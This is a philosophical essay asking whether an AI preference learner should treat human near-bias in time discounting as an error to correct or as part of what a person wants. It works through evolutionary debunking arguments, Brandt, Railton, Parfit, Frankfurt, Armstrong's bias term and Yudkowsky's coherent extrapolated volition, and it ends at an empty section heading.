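A simpler case shows why the average falls steeply at first and slowly later. Suppose half of all places are dangerous and half are safe, and each day crows strip half the surviving bushes in dangerous places and a tenth in safe ones. For a bird that can't tell which kind of place it is in, the first day of waiting reduces the chance of a meal by 30 per cent. The eleventh day reduces it by only about 10 per cent, because a bush that has lasted ten days is almost certainly in a safe place. Selection only has to favour birds whose urges weaken with delay at about the right rate, so the birds don't have to work any of this out.

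Sozou's model doesn't account for changes of mind. Dasgupta and Maskin explain those by uncertainty about when a reward will arrive. In their example, a blackbird can watch only one of two bushes. Suppose the raspberries are worth 10 and due on day 10, while the blackberries are worth 14 and due on day 20. Each crop has a 4 per cent chance of ripening on any earlier day, and crows arrive to eat the fruit at a rate of 0.1 a day. By Dasgupta and Maskin's formula, the blackberries are worth 5.22 at the start and the raspberries 4.74, so the bird watches the blackberries. If nothing has ripened or been eaten by day 5, the blackberries are worth 6.22 and the raspberries 6.52, so the bird should switch. The ranking changes because much of the blackberries' appeal was the chance of an early crop, and that chance has shrunk.

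For the bird, switching is the best policy. The same urge misleads people when the date of the reward is fixed. Someone who starts saving for Christmas in January may feel a growing urge to spend the money in August. Dasgupta and Maskin argue that people and animals who repeatedly face such cases learn to restrain themselves. People have used savings accounts that lock the money away until Christmas, and laboratory pigeons have learned to commit themselves to the larger, later reward.

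In both models, nearness matters only because it affects the bird's chances of eating. Neither assumes that an early berry does the bird more good than a late one. But the cause of near-bias need not be risk. Robson and Robalino (2025) use models of population growth to show that selection might have produced realistic rates of pure time preference among hunter-gatherers, who had little chance to save or borrow. This would change the first premise but not the conclusion, since the cause would still be reproduction.

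The argument is open to doubt. The models show only that selection could have produced near-bias, although pigeons, rats and monkeys also discount hyperbolically, which suggests that the cause is old. A more serious worry is that selection also explains why people dislike pain, and hardly anyone concludes that pain doesn't matter. Someone who wants to debunk near-bias alone has to explain how it differs from the dislike of pain. Perhaps people in pain can tell directly that it is bad, whereas they can't tell from an experience itself how long they waited for it.

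### From debunking to correction

The conclusion is about whether near-bias is a good guide to what matters, and the learner's job is to find out what a person wants. Selection gave people a taste for salt for reasons that have nothing to do with whether saltiness is a good thing, but a system that orders someone's groceries shouldn't leave out the crisps. A person can want salt without believing that it has any special merit, so debunking that belief would leave the preference where it was. Near-bias may be like this. To show that the learner should remove it, the argument needs two more premises:

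5. A preference counts towards what the learner should pursue for a person only if it would survive the person's knowledge of where it came from.
6. Near-bias would not survive that knowledge.

The taste for salt passes this test, because people who learn its history still enjoy crisps. Premise 5 is a claim about which preferences have authority, and the debunking argument does not support it. Premise 6 is a prediction about psychology. Someone may have excellent reasons to think near-bias ought to fade on reflection and yet be wrong to expect that it will.

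Sidgwick would not have needed either premise. He thought a person's good consists of pleasure, so a system that served that good would weigh each pleasure by its size and ignore the person's impatience. It would use choices only as evidence of what the person enjoys. Anyone who wants a system to follow the person's own preferences but remove near-bias needs an account of which preferences count, and Richard Brandt and Peter Railton each offered one.

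### Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Brandt proposed testing a desire by repeatedly and vividly bringing the relevant facts to mind, a procedure he called cognitive psychotherapy. He counted a desire as rational if it would survive this procedure and irrational otherwise. For example, someone who fears all dogs because one bit them in childhood might lose the fear by dwelling on how rarely dogs bite. The relevant facts can include a desire's origins, so Brandt's test supports premise 5. If knowing where near-bias came from would extinguish it, the learner has no reason to preserve it.

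Some impatience would probably fade under Brandt's procedure, which makes people picture in detail the distant events they tend to picture dimly. A smoker who imagines breathlessness at 60 as clearly as tonight's cigarette may well find the cigarette less attractive. But if the smoker had underestimated how bad the breathlessness would be because they pictured it dimly, their mistake was a miscalculation rather than near-bias. Experiments on miscalculation can help show how much measured impatience comes from such mistakes.

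The rest looks harder to change. *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, a critical discussion of the theory, describes a hypothetical 20-year-old who knows that at 60 they will be terrified of dying from lung cancer, but finds 60 too far away to worry about. They already know the important fact. Going over it again may frighten them, but it doesn't tell them how much their fear at 60 should count at 20.

Brandt's therapy also suits learned desires better than inborn ones. *Brandt's Instrumentalism* describes it as an attempt to modify associations that a person picked up in childhood through conditioning. The fear of dogs rests on a false generalisation that the person can unlearn. If selection built near-bias into us, it may not rest on any such generalisation. The evolutionary story that is supposed to discredit near-bias therefore also gives us a reason to expect that it would survive Brandt's test.

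Sullivan's own experience suggests the same. In an essay also called *Time Biases*, Sullivan (2014) says she remains near-biased after allowing for probabilities. She is confident that a bad tooth will hurt more if she waits and that she will regret having too little saved at 65, but she still puts off the dentist and underfunds her pension. One philosopher's testimony is weaker evidence than an experiment, and thinking about arguments differs from Brandt's repeated, vivid rehearsal. But if someone who has studied the case against near-bias this closely still has it, knowledge alone seems unlikely to remove it from everyone else. Brandt's test would then count the remaining near-bias as rational.

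### Railton's ideal adviser

Railton's test, which doesn't require a desire to disappear, involves an actual person, A, and an improved version, A+, who has "complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his environment" and reasons perfectly about means and ends. On this test, what is good for A is what A+ would want A to want, or seek, in A's actual circumstances. *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007) discusses the passage from "Moral Realism" (1986) in which Railton describes the test.

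We ask what A+ would want the uninformed walker to do because A+ knows more than the walker does. A+ knows that the noodle shop is closed and so has no use for a phone call to check, but would want the walker to make one. If we asked only what A+ wants for A+, we would wrongly conclude that the call wouldn't help the walker.

A+ also knows A's psychology and history, including why A discounts. Railton's account therefore gives a version of premise 5 in which a preference counts if A+, knowing where it came from, would still want A to act on it. This suits the case for correction better than Brandt's test does, because A+ might know that A will always be tempted by the donut and still want A to walk past it.

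Whether A+ would want that depends on whether A+ is near-biased too. Railton improves A's information and reasoning but doesn't replace A's basic concerns. At the gym door, two advisers who know all the facts can still disagree. One who adopts the member's present weights recommends going home, while one who counts every moment equally recommends exercise.

Adam Smith described a neutral adviser in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments*. In a passage Brink quotes, Smith's "impartial spectator" feels neither the fatigue of the person's present work nor the pull of their present appetites, and so sees their present and future at nearly the same distance. His neutrality comes from being outside the person's life rather than from what he knows. There is some evidence that an outside view reduces bias about time. According to Timmerman, Sullivan's book covers studies in which people preferred their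 own pain to be in the past but mostly did not show the same bias about other people's. Those studies concern past and future pain, so they are only indirect evidence about near-bias.

Full information isn't enough to reach temporal neutrality, so a defender of correction also has to specify that A+ looks at A's life from outside, as Smith's spectator does.

### An adviser too unlike the person

Connie Rosati and David Sobel both doubt that a person's fully informed self could speak for the actual person. According to Norlin's (1995) review of her paper, Rosati starts from the idea that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about. *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* similarly holds that the goals we use to judge a life must not be completely alien to the person living it. A's fully informed self, A+, has absorbed every relevant fact and imagined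 every life open to A from the inside, and so might have very different concerns from A. The smoker could reasonably ask why the wishes of someone so different should determine what is good for them.

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that the approach is unworkable. One difficulty is that you may have to live a life to know what it is like, and living one changes how you would experience the next. Someone who has been a hermit for forty years will not experience city life as a lifelong city-dweller does. There may be no single point of view from which a person could fully appreciate all the lives open to them, and so no A+ to consult.

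Railton's indirect question lets him answer the charge that A+ is a stranger. His reply, which Shemmer (2011) discusses in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, relies on his idea of what a person would "want himself to want". A+ isn't imposing A+'s own tastes, since an adviser who has lost all interest in cigarettes can still consider how much the smoker enjoys them, how hard quitting will be and what else the smoker has to look forward to.

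Rosati also objects that full information accounts identify a person with their current motivations, though someone may have ideals that conflict with those motivations. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, answers by counting the ideals among the motivations. A+ would then take into account the smoker's wish to be someone who keeps resolutions. This leaves open whether such meta-preferences should decide the matter.

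These replies ensure that the advice fits A's situation, but they don't show that A has reason to accept the adviser's priorities. A parent's advice can fit a child's circumstances and still reflect what the parent cares about. The replies also don't help with Sobel's worry about whether A+ could exist.

A defender of correction can avoid much of the trouble by requiring less of the adviser, who doesn't need to know what it is like to be a hermit to judge near-bias. It might be enough to explain to the smoker why humans discount and have them imagine the next forty years as vividly as tonight. The resulting adviser would still be recognisably the smoker and have a good claim to speak for them. But this modest change is close to Brandt's test, and some near-bias would probably survive it. A more detached adviser could remove the rest, which would also avoid the choice between removing only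 present bias and removing all discounting, though the smoker would then have more reason to question whether the system was following their own preferences.

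## The case for counting near-bias as part of what a person wants

To correct the smoker's impatience, a system has to treat it as a mistake, which means the smoker must have got something wrong. Medical evidence can prove a smoker wrong if they think cigarettes are harmless. But it is harder to say what a smoker has got wrong if they know the risks and still want tonight's cigarette more than easier breathing at 60.

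### Preferences and false beliefs

David Hume thought that such a person makes no mistake. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* he argued that a desire conflicts with reason only when it depends on a false belief, and that even then the fault lies in the belief. Parfit (1984), in *Rationality and Time*, quotes Hume's claim that it is not contrary to reason to prefer "my own acknowledged lesser good to my greater", where "acknowledged" means that the person knows which good is the lesser.

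If Hume is right, most near-bias can survive the evolutionary debunking argument, as the taste for salt does, because it doesn't rest on a belief that nearer pleasures matter more. One smoker might keep smoking because they think old people mind breathlessness less than young people do, and undermining that belief may weaken the preference. Another smoker expects to mind breathlessness just as much when they are old, but would still rather have the cigarette. Learning how natural selection produced this second smoker's preference doesn't undermine anything the preference depends on.

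This would also explain why Sullivan remains near-biased despite her own arguments against it.

The Humean also has to say that Garfield's aversion to pain on Mondays isn't a mistake, which most people find hard to accept. This is less strange as a rule for a preference learner, because a booking system that had learned Garfield's preferences would offer him a Tuesday appointment with anaesthetic.

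A bigger gap in the Humean view is that it doesn't give a system a way to choose between the walker's two rankings, one at the start and another beside the shop, if neither can be false.

### Parfit's present-aim theory

In *Reasons and Persons*, also from 1984, Parfit describes the present-aim theory of rationality, which supports following the person's ranking at the moment of choice. Under this theory, you should do whatever would best achieve the aims you have now, whereas under the self-interest theory you should do whatever would be best for you over your whole life. In the simplest version of the present-aim theory, all your present desires count. A second version counts the desires you would have if you knew the facts and were thinking clearly. A third also excludes desires that are irrational in themselves, and Parfit's example is a man who doesn't care about any agony he will suffer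 on a future Tuesday.

In the simplest version, the naive gym member acts rationally throughout. Buying the membership is rational because the full plan is then worth 1, and going home at the door is rational because going in is then worth −1. The theory permits this even though the member ends up paying for nothing. It also permits precautions, since a member who foresees the change of mind may already want to prevent it. The second version does not permit smoking by people who underestimate the harm. The third would not permit anyone to smoke if near-bias were as irrational as indifference to Tuesdays. So the theory can accommodate near-bias without showing that it is rational.

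In *Rationality and Time*, Parfit tests the case against near-bias on an imaginary man called Proximus, who cares more about the nearer future simply because it is nearer. Proximus knows the facts, thinks clearly and will put off a mild pain even if the delay makes it much worse. Parfit thinks the best objection is that a pain hurts just as much when it is further off. But a pain also hurts just as much when it is someone else's, and the self-interest theory lets you care more about your own. So anyone who holds that theory can't use the objection against Proximus.

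Strict utilitarians can consistently reject near-bias because they also reject favouring oneself over others. A preference learner is in a weaker position to do so, because it already gives its user's lunch more weight than a hungrier stranger's only because the user cares more about it. If caring is enough there, its designers need a reason why it is not enough when the user favours tonight over next year. Brink offers one, which is that the person who waits is compensated by the later reward, while the stranger who goes hungry gets nothing. That explains why imposing a sacrifice on a stranger is less fair than imposing one on yourself, but Proximus objects to waiting because he doesn't want to wait, not because he thinks it is unfair.

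Another objection is that near-bias makes people's lives go worse. Parfit replies that this gives them a reason to try to lose it, but doesn't make it irrational. Someone in mourning may have good reason to want their grief to fade, but the grief is still not a mistake. He thinks near-bias and our greater concern for the future than for the past are both probably bad for us on the whole.

Parfit answers the evolutionary objection by comparing near-bias with our relief when pain is over. If we should rise above near-bias because evolution gave it to us, we should also give up that relief. Parfit imagines a man called Timeless who has done so. When a nurse tells him that his ten-hour operation was yesterday rather than today, he is as gloomy as before, because the ordeal is just as long and just as much a part of his life. Most people think Timeless is missing something. Greene and Sullivan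 would agree with him, so the comparison doesn't work against them. But anyone who wants to keep the relief and discard near-bias needs a reason to treat them differently, and the evolutionary explanation alone doesn't provide one.

Parfit also questions the opposite view by suggesting that the feeling that nearness obviously can't matter may come partly from teaching. Philosophers have taught the self-interest theory for more than two thousand years, and Christian writers were glad to use it because it implied that sinners who knew they were going to hell were fools. Near-bias also includes feelings people wouldn't disown, such as the mounting excitement in a theatre as the lights go down.

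### Near-bias that changes its mind

Proximus could be an exponential discounter who never revises a plan. People who do revise their plans are harder to defend, because they can lose out by their own standards. Ahmed (2018), in *Rationality and Future Discounting*, gives the example of Alice, who expects 60 units of well-being on Wednesday and 60 on Thursday. On Monday, she counts a unit on Thursday as worth 0.8 units on Wednesday, so she gladly gives up 20 units on Wednesday for 30 more on Thursday. By Tuesday, with Wednesday so close, she counts a unit on Thursday as worth only 0.2 units on Wednesday, so she gladly gives up 40 units on Thursday for 10 more on Wednesday. The two trades leave her with 50 units on each day instead of 60.

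| | Wednesday | Thursday |
|---|---|---|
| At first | 60 | 60 |
| After Monday's trade | 40 | 90 |
| After Tuesday's trade | 50 | 50 |

Alice agreed to both trades and is worse off on both days.

Ahmed uses the example of Alice to challenge what he considers the best justification for discounting, Parfit's appeal to weakening psychological connections. Suppose that Alice loses half of her current memories and a fifth of her current character traits each day, and that both matter equally. Her concern for herself in two days is then 68 per cent of her concern for herself tomorrow, while her concern for herself in three days is 72 per cent of her concern for herself in two. Her memories fade faster and leave mostly the longer-lasting traits, so her discounting becomes gentler with distance, as it does on a hyperbolic curve. If she discounts like this every day, a trader can exploit her. Ahmed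 concludes that Parfit's suggestion supports only a form of discounting that is arguably irrational.

Callender (2021), in *The Normative Standard for Future Discounting*, cites Ahmed as a defender of this kind of discounting, but Ahmed argues against it. Callender does defend non-exponential discounting, and he is less troubled by exploitation. To exploit Alice, a trader must know when she will change her mind and at what price, and most people never meet such a trader. But gyms may profit from some people's changes of mind. Ahmed mentions people who buy annual memberships and hardly use them, though he notes that overconfidence could also explain this.

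Callender also doubts that rational people must stand by their earlier preferences. It would seem odd to buy a bright orange car only because you had wanted one ten years ago. He also doubts that anyone can separate a preference about time from the changes that come with it. Children outgrow toys, and adults grow old and die, so people have ordinary reasons to value some later goods less. To isolate a "pure" time preference, we would have to imagine someone who does not age or expect to die. Callender asks why the preferences of someone so unlike us should guide our choices, which is close to Rosati's complaint about fully informed advisers.

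These points defend the smoker better than the walker. A great deal can change in forty years, but hardly anything changes in the two steps between the start and the corner by the donut shop. Callender accepts that exponential discounting is the right standard for someone setting an alarm for the next morning, who will wake up as much the same person with much the same need for an income. The walk to lunch is more like setting the alarm than like smoking. Greene adds that Callender's arguments are conditional. They may show that inconsistent discounting is permissible if any discounting is, but someone who believes in temporal neutrality denies that any discounting is permissible.

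### Looking for the inner rational agent

Even if near-bias is irrational, the person may not have an unbiased preference for a system to discover. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) criticise economists who assume that such a preference exists. These economists practise preference purification, which means they treat inconsistent choices as errors and try to reconstruct what the person would have chosen without them. Infante and colleagues argue that this pictures each person as an inner rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. Psychologists have found many of the shell's mechanisms, but nobody has explained how the inner agent reasons or why its preferences would be consistent.

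Inconsistency alone doesn't show which choice is the error. In one experiment that Infante and colleagues describe, students who had been given a coffee mug valued it at a median of $7.12, while students choosing between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. Owning a mug seems a poor reason to value it twice as highly, but the owners might have valued it too highly or the choosers too little.

To test whether better reasoning would settle such cases, Infante and colleagues imagine an ordinary man called Joe, who picks whichever of cake and fruit is at the front of a cafeteria counter. They give him Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control, and call the result SuperReasoner. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much better the fruit is for his health and how much more he would enjoy the cake. If these facts don't settle which is better overall, he breaks no rule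 of reasoning by following his inclination, which, like Joe's, is to take whichever is at the front. His choices would still depend on the display, so they couldn't reveal a stable preference hidden in Joe.

Of the methods Infante and colleagues examine, the closest to removing k is meant for doctors who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient. The doctor fits a model to the patient's earlier answers about risky options, including how the patient weights probabilities. People typically treat the difference between 99 per cent and certainty as larger than the difference between 10 and 11 per cent, much as a hyperbolic discounter treats the first day's wait as longer than the thirty-first. The doctor then replaces the fitted weights with "unbiased" ones. Infante and colleagues ask what error this corrects. Patients who have just heard that a risk is 1 per cent don't believe that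 it is something else. They only seem to when their choices are compared with a model that they may never have used.

The same objection applies to a preference learner that removes k from the walker's choices, which takes four steps:

1. The program fits a utility function U and a discount constant k to the walker's path. This describes the choices and does not call any of them a mistake.
2. The designers interpret k as a distortion. But the walker knows that the donut is one step away and the cafe three, and may know exactly how each meal will feel. It is hard to find a false belief or a faulty inference for k to represent.
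3. They set k to 0. Beside the shop, the donut's lead of 3.67 to 2.90 becomes a lead for the cafe of 14 to 6. The arithmetic is correct, and setting k to 0 gives a familiar, simpler formula, but that is a fact about the formula.
4. The program reports that the walker really prefers the cafe. This needs some process in the walker that ranks the meals 14 to 6. The path is no evidence of one, because a model with the discounting inside the utilities predicts the same path.

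Infante and colleagues would allow a more modest use of the corrected numbers. A doctor may need a tidy model to decide at all, and can adjust the patient's answers to fit it without claiming to have found the patient's hidden preferences. A system could likewise advise walkers by U because the advice is consistent and leads to better lunches. It would then be acting like the parent in another of their examples, who limits a small child's chocolate. The parent may well be right to set the limit, even though the child isn't mistaken about wanting the chocolate.

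Defenders of purification can reply that the inner agent is the slow, reflective part of the mind. Infante and colleagues answer that reflective thinking evolved later than our automatic responses and seems largely to support them, so there is no obvious reason to expect it to produce complete and consistent preferences by itself. *The econ within or the econ above* offers a better reply that needs no inner agent. It bases purification on structural rationality, meaning that a person's attitudes fit together. This avoids the psychological objection but doesn't justify a preference learner in setting k = 0, because the walker's preferences would fit together whether they favoured the cafe throughout or the donut throughout.

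### A criterion that never overrules a choice

If nothing inside the walker breaks the tie between the two rankings, a system could leave it unbroken. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose a standard of welfare that does this. They describe each choice situation by the options and the conditions in which the person chooses, such as the time of day. One option is better than another only if, in every situation the analyst admits as evidence, the person never chooses the second when the first is available. Under weak assumptions, the resulting rankings contain no cycles, and no other standard can rank more options without overruling some choice. Bernheim explains that they define welfare by choice itself, not by well-being or the aims behind the choice. They therefore do not need an inner agent.

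The hyperbolic discounter in the earlier example, with k = 1, can have $100 on one day or a larger payment the day after. The analyst admits choices made at two times, 30 days before the first payment and on the day of that payment.

| Larger payment | Choice 30 days ahead | Choice on the day | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| $102 | $100 | $100 | $100 is better |
| $110 | $110 | $100 | No verdict |
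| $210 | $210 | $210 | $210 is better |

When the larger payment is $110, the person chooses each payment over the other once, so neither counts as better. The same is true for any larger payment between about $103 and $200. For someone this impatient, the standard doesn't rank the options in most of the cases where anyone would want advice.

It also doesn't settle whether the gym member at the door should go in or go home. This weakens the case for correcting near-bias, but it doesn't support the present-aim theory, since going home is no better than going in. In practice, a system that offers no advice leaves the decision to the person at the door.

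Bernheim and Rangel allow the analyst to discard some choices and so reach more verdicts. Infante and colleagues explain that, on this approach, a choice is suspect if the conditions impaired the person's ability to attend to information, process it or do what they wanted. If the analyst discarded the choice made on the day, $110 would rank above $100. But if the person understood the offer, the only remaining ground for discarding that choice is that they failed to do what they wanted, which assumes that they wanted to wait.

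The earlier choice may not deserve priority, because it too can reflect a passing appetite. The experiment in which people chose snacks a week in advance also varied the time of day when they chose. For snacks arriving at the same time, people picked unhealthy ones more often if they chose in the late afternoon, when most were hungrier.

### The smoker who regrets it

Parfit stipulates that Proximus has no regrets, so that he can be fairly compared with self-interested people, who don't usually regret favouring themselves. The smoker, however, regrets every cigarette, and even Hume called his own near-bias a "natural infirmity" that he might "very much regret". Such regret is the most serious difficulty for counting near-bias as part of what a person wants, because the objection relies only on the smoker's own attitudes. If desires count without justification, the desire to quit counts too,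 and a system that uses only purchase data omits it.

Part of the regret may arise only because people care much less about pleasures once they are past. Callender describes a steady exponential discounter who spends a fortune on a wild weekend and regrets it on Monday morning, when the fun is over and the bills are still to come. Someone who doesn't discount the future at all could have the same experience with a donut that gives 10 now and −4 later. Compared with skipping lunch, the donut is worth 6, but just after eating it the person has only the −4 ahead of them. Regret after a cigarette therefore doesn't rule out that the smoker has always cared much more about this year than about old age. The smoker's hope tonight not to smoke tomorrow is harder to explain this way, since tomorrow's cigarette is still a pleasure to come.

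Defenders can also deny that a wish about one's own desires automatically overrides them. Callender thinks coffee ice cream is more sophisticated than chocolate and would like to be sophisticated, but he doubts that this should settle which flavour he has. We often revise our ideals because of what we ordinarily like, and we may be glad we did. A smoker might want to quit only because friends disapprove. But many smokers have better reasons, and a defender who appeals to cases of disapproval can no longer treat buying cigarettes as conclusive evidence of what the smoker wants.

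Infante and colleagues point out that people who know their choices are inconsistent may still want others to respect them. A smoker can regret smoking and still be furious with an assistant that quietly drops cigarettes from the shopping order. This is a good reason for the assistant to act carefully, but it doesn't show that the smoker values cigarettes as highly as the purchases suggest.

Defenders should probably concede the case of the smoker and keep that of Proximus. Infante and colleagues themselves allow that a model with two competing systems may be reasonable for drug users who repeatedly try and fail to quit, though they are more sceptical about using it for everyday inconsistency. Near-bias would then count as part of what a person wants unless that person disowns it. It would count for a walker who enjoys the donut and never thinks of it again, but not for the smoker. But the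 two might have the same k and equally impulsive records, so a system could treat them differently only if it had information about what each thought of their own impatience.

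## The case for letting the person's own considered judgement decide

A third view builds on the difference between the smoker, who hates wanting the next cigarette, and the walker, who happily eats a donut. On this view, impatience is an error if the person, on reflection, doesn't want it to drive their choices, and part of what they want if they are content for it to do so.

A preference learner that adopts this view doesn't have to settle whether near-bias is irrational, which is useful because experts disagree. According to Latham, Miller and Norton (2023), *Against a normative asymmetry between near- and future-bias*, most philosophers have thought that near-bias is irrational in itself, while economists today mostly object to it only when it makes people change their plans.

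### Frankfurt's three addicts

The philosophical source of this view is Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). A first-order desire is a desire for something like a cigarette, and a second-order desire is a desire about your own desires. Frankfurt focused on second-order volitions, which are wishes that a particular desire be the one that moves you to act. He imagined a doctor who wants to feel an addict's craving to understand his patients, but doesn't want to act on it. People can be divided about near-bias in the same way. You might enjoy the growing excitement before a holiday and still not want nearness to decide how much you pay into your pension.

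Frankfurt compared three addicts who crave the same drug. The unwilling addict also wants to resist the craving, and sides with that wish. When he takes the drug anyway, he can say he was moved by "a force other than his own". The willing addict is happy with his craving and would try to revive it if it faded. The third is a "wanton", Frankfurt's word for someone with no second-order volitions. A wanton can have conflicting desires, but "he does not care about his will" (quoted in the university notes *Frankfurt's Theory*).

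The smoker resembles the unwilling addict. Parfit's Proximus, who puts off pain and never regrets it, resembles the willing one if he also approves of being that way. Many people have probably never considered how steeply they discount. On this one matter they resemble the wanton, so a learner needs a default for them.

Frankfurt was explaining free will, and his account doesn't by itself show that a disowned desire doesn't count towards what somebody wants. Scanlon distinguishes when we are morally responsible for a desire from what makes it truly ours. He says a desire might be ours because of its role in our life or its relation to our other desires. Someone who drops everything on a sunny afternoon may have built friendships and holidays around doing so, without ever forming an opinion about it. That is a reason to leave impatience alone by default when a person has no view of it.

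### Armstrong's bias term

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, turned this idea into a proposal for preference learners. In his simple model,

R = R_r − B

R_r is the reward function that the person's behaviour reveals if we take their choices at face value, B is a bias term, and R is what the system should pursue for them. B includes only what the person regards as a bias.

The smoker from earlier smokes on 99 evenings out of 100, which makes a cigarette worth about 4.6 units more than abstaining when α is 1. Those 4.6 units could be 5 units of enjoyment minus 0.4 units of later harm, which impatience has discounted from 8. If the smoker rejects this discounting, B is 7.6 and R is −3, so the system should help them quit. If a smoker with the same record of purchases is content with the discounting, B is 0 and R is 4.6, so the system should keep ordering cigarettes.

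Armstrong's bias term avoids one of the main objections to preference purification. Infante and colleagues complained that economists were trying to reconstruct the preferences of a rational agent nobody had found. The smoker's disapproval, by contrast, is an attitude a real person has and can express.

Armstrong divides meta-preferences, which are preferences about one's own preferences or ways of deciding, into two kinds. An unendorsed factor is something that influences a person's decisions against their wishes, such as prejudice or worry. A decision desideratum is a property they want their decisions to have but that is missing, such as short-term consistency. He admits that the distinction is not sharp, since someone who changes plans as a reward approaches could describe the problem either way.

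The distinction can still change the advice. If the cafe's delayed payoff in the donut shop example falls from 12 to 9, the cafe is worth 11 and the donut 6 without discounting. With k = 1, the donut is ahead from the start of the walk, by 1.70 to 1.62, and stays ahead until the walker reaches the shop. A walker who only wants to be consistent already is, so the system should not steer them away from the donut. But a walker who doesn't want nearness to count at all should go to the cafe.

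Higher levels can also overrule lower ones. Armstrong retells a joke in which a diner chooses apple pie over blueberry, hears there is also cherry, and switches to blueberry. Most of us would rather not let an option we turn down affect our choice like this. But a polite guest who takes the second-largest slice of cake is also responding to a slice they don't take, and would happily keep doing so. Here a third-level preference makes an exception to a second-level one. Similarly, someone might want to procrastinate less without losing the daydreaming that helps their imagination.

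Armstrong assumes for simplicity that higher-level preferences always override lower-level ones, though he admits he doesn't know how to weigh one level against another. This assumption is hard to accept for impatience, because a mild wish to be less impulsive, felt twice a year, would override a strong and lasting love of spontaneous treats.

He admits two other difficulties. People know their own meta-preferences only roughly, so the system has to estimate them from noisy evidence. The system may also influence people's answers by how it asks. *Some Middle School Students Want Behavior Commitment Devices* illustrates how large this effect can be. Researchers offered pupils a commitment device, which helps people stick to a plan by limiting or penalising their later choices. When pupils were enrolled unless they opted out, 52.9 per cent took part, compared with 36.2 per cent when they had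 to opt in. A system that treated enrolment as endorsement would therefore count nearly 50 per cent more pupils as disowning their impulses, only because the default had changed.

Armstrong suggests learning from the past year's behaviour, which the system can no longer influence. But behaviour reveals only some meta-preferences. The system might fill the gaps by estimating what the person would have endorsed if asked, but its choice of hypothetical questions could then affect the result. He concludes that the system should stay close to the meta-preferences people feel most strongly.

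### The people we wished we were

Armstrong's model uses the judgements people already make, or would make if asked. Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) also includes the judgements they would reach after changing in ways they want to change. The essay describes what a superintelligent AI should do for humanity as a whole, but much of it concerns a single person called Fred.

Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. We would naturally say he really wants box B, because he would choose it if he knew more. So far this resembles Railton's ideal adviser. But Yudkowsky also asks what we would want if we "were more the people we wished we were". In his example, Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people, but his real motive is hatred. Fred believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to become someone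 who hates nobody. If he hated less, his plan would horrify him. Yudkowsky concludes that killing Steve is not part of what Fred wants in the relevant sense, although no fact about Steve would have changed Fred's mind.

Similarly, the smoker may know every fact about smoking and still want the cigarette, but wish to be someone who isn't controlled by tonight's craving. The clause about the people we wished we were gives that wish some weight, which full information alone did not.

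Ideals can be foolish too. Someone might wish to be a tireless ascetic after reading one admiring biography. Yudkowsky therefore adds the condition that the extrapolation should use only the desires that the person would want it to use. We would have to check whether Fred would want a given desire included before working out what his improved self wants.

Yudkowsky measures how far an extrapolation has gone by how hard it would be to explain to the person. At a short distance, they would readily agree once they heard the explanation. At a medium distance, they would need a long education first, and at a long distance the conclusion would baffle them. Fred's change of heart about Steve is at a medium distance. The smoker's wish to quit is at no distance, since the smoker already expresses it. Persuading Proximus to give up near-bias might take years of philosophy, and it might not work.

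Yudkowsky thinks that in everyday life, nobody should extrapolate a friend's wishes beyond what the friend would readily accept. If the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it". Even for a powerful AI, he wants distant extrapolations to count more as warnings than as instructions. If our far-off selves would probably love cheesecake for reasons we can't understand, that is a good reason not to destroy the cheesecakes we have, but a poor reason to fill our lives with cheesecake. By the same reasoning, a prediction that a 20-year-old will one day disown their impatience might justify warning them before they irreversibly cash in a pension, but it wouldn't justify signing them up for a daily run.

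According to the LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky considered the essay obsolete almost immediately, because in it he had confused a starting procedure for an AI with a description of a good place to live. That criticism concerns the plan for humanity and doesn't affect the point about one person's ideals.

### Two people hear about the crows

The evolutionary debunking argument could justify correction only with the extra premise that near-bias would not survive people's knowledge of where it came from. On the third view, the person's own judgement decides, so this premise can be true of one person and false of another. The desire also doesn't have to disappear to be an error, whereas under Brandt's test it did. Sullivan's remaining near-bias would pass Brandt's test, but it is an error on the third view because she disowns it.

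Two hypothetical colleagues, Ines and Joel, discount equally steeply. Each has just spent a bonus on a weekend away and put nothing into a pension. Both then hear that they may have inherited their impatience from animals that benefited from eating berries before crows could take them.

Ines had taken the pull of the weekend as a sign that it mattered more than comfort at 70. She now thinks the pull is a crude response to a kind of risk that her pension doesn't face. She still feels it, but she doesn't want it to decide how much she saves. Joel finds this explanation interesting but says he likes having things soon, whatever the reason. He never thought that nearer pleasures were more important, so the explanation doesn't undermine his preference. The system should now treat Ines's impatience as a bias, but not Joel's.

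Learning what causes a preference can change whether people endorse it, by showing them that they don't meet their own standards. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* gives the example of someone who campaigns against green shoes, supposedly out of kindness. If they could see a printout of their emotions, they would find a lot of bitterness towards people who wear green shoes, and would reconsider. Someone who had never claimed to be kind might read the same printout and keep campaigning.

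Ines might also have reacted to the mere mention of evolution, which can make any feeling sound primitive. The system could check this by telling her that selection also explains her love for her children. If she keeps the love and still disowns the impatience, she is responding to the mismatch between the conditions that favoured impatience and decisions about pensions. If she starts to doubt both, the system has learned more about how suggestible she is than about what she values.

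This approach also handles a problem for the debunking argument. Parfit asked why anyone should give up near-bias because of its origins while keeping their relief when pain is over. Two studies by Latham and colleagues suggest that near-bias and our preference for past over future pain share at least part of their explanation, which makes Parfit's question more pressing. Ines might have to give up both if their cause decided the matter. Letting her own judgement decide allows her to disown one and keep the other, even after she learns that they have a common source.

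Greene would say that Joel is still making a mistake. Joel may be, but a learner that follows Joel's judgement has no grounds for correcting it, even if he knows he is heading for a miserable old age. Anyone who finds that intolerable has to let the learner put Joel's welfare above his considered wishes, as Sidgwick would have.

### Locked savings and gym contracts

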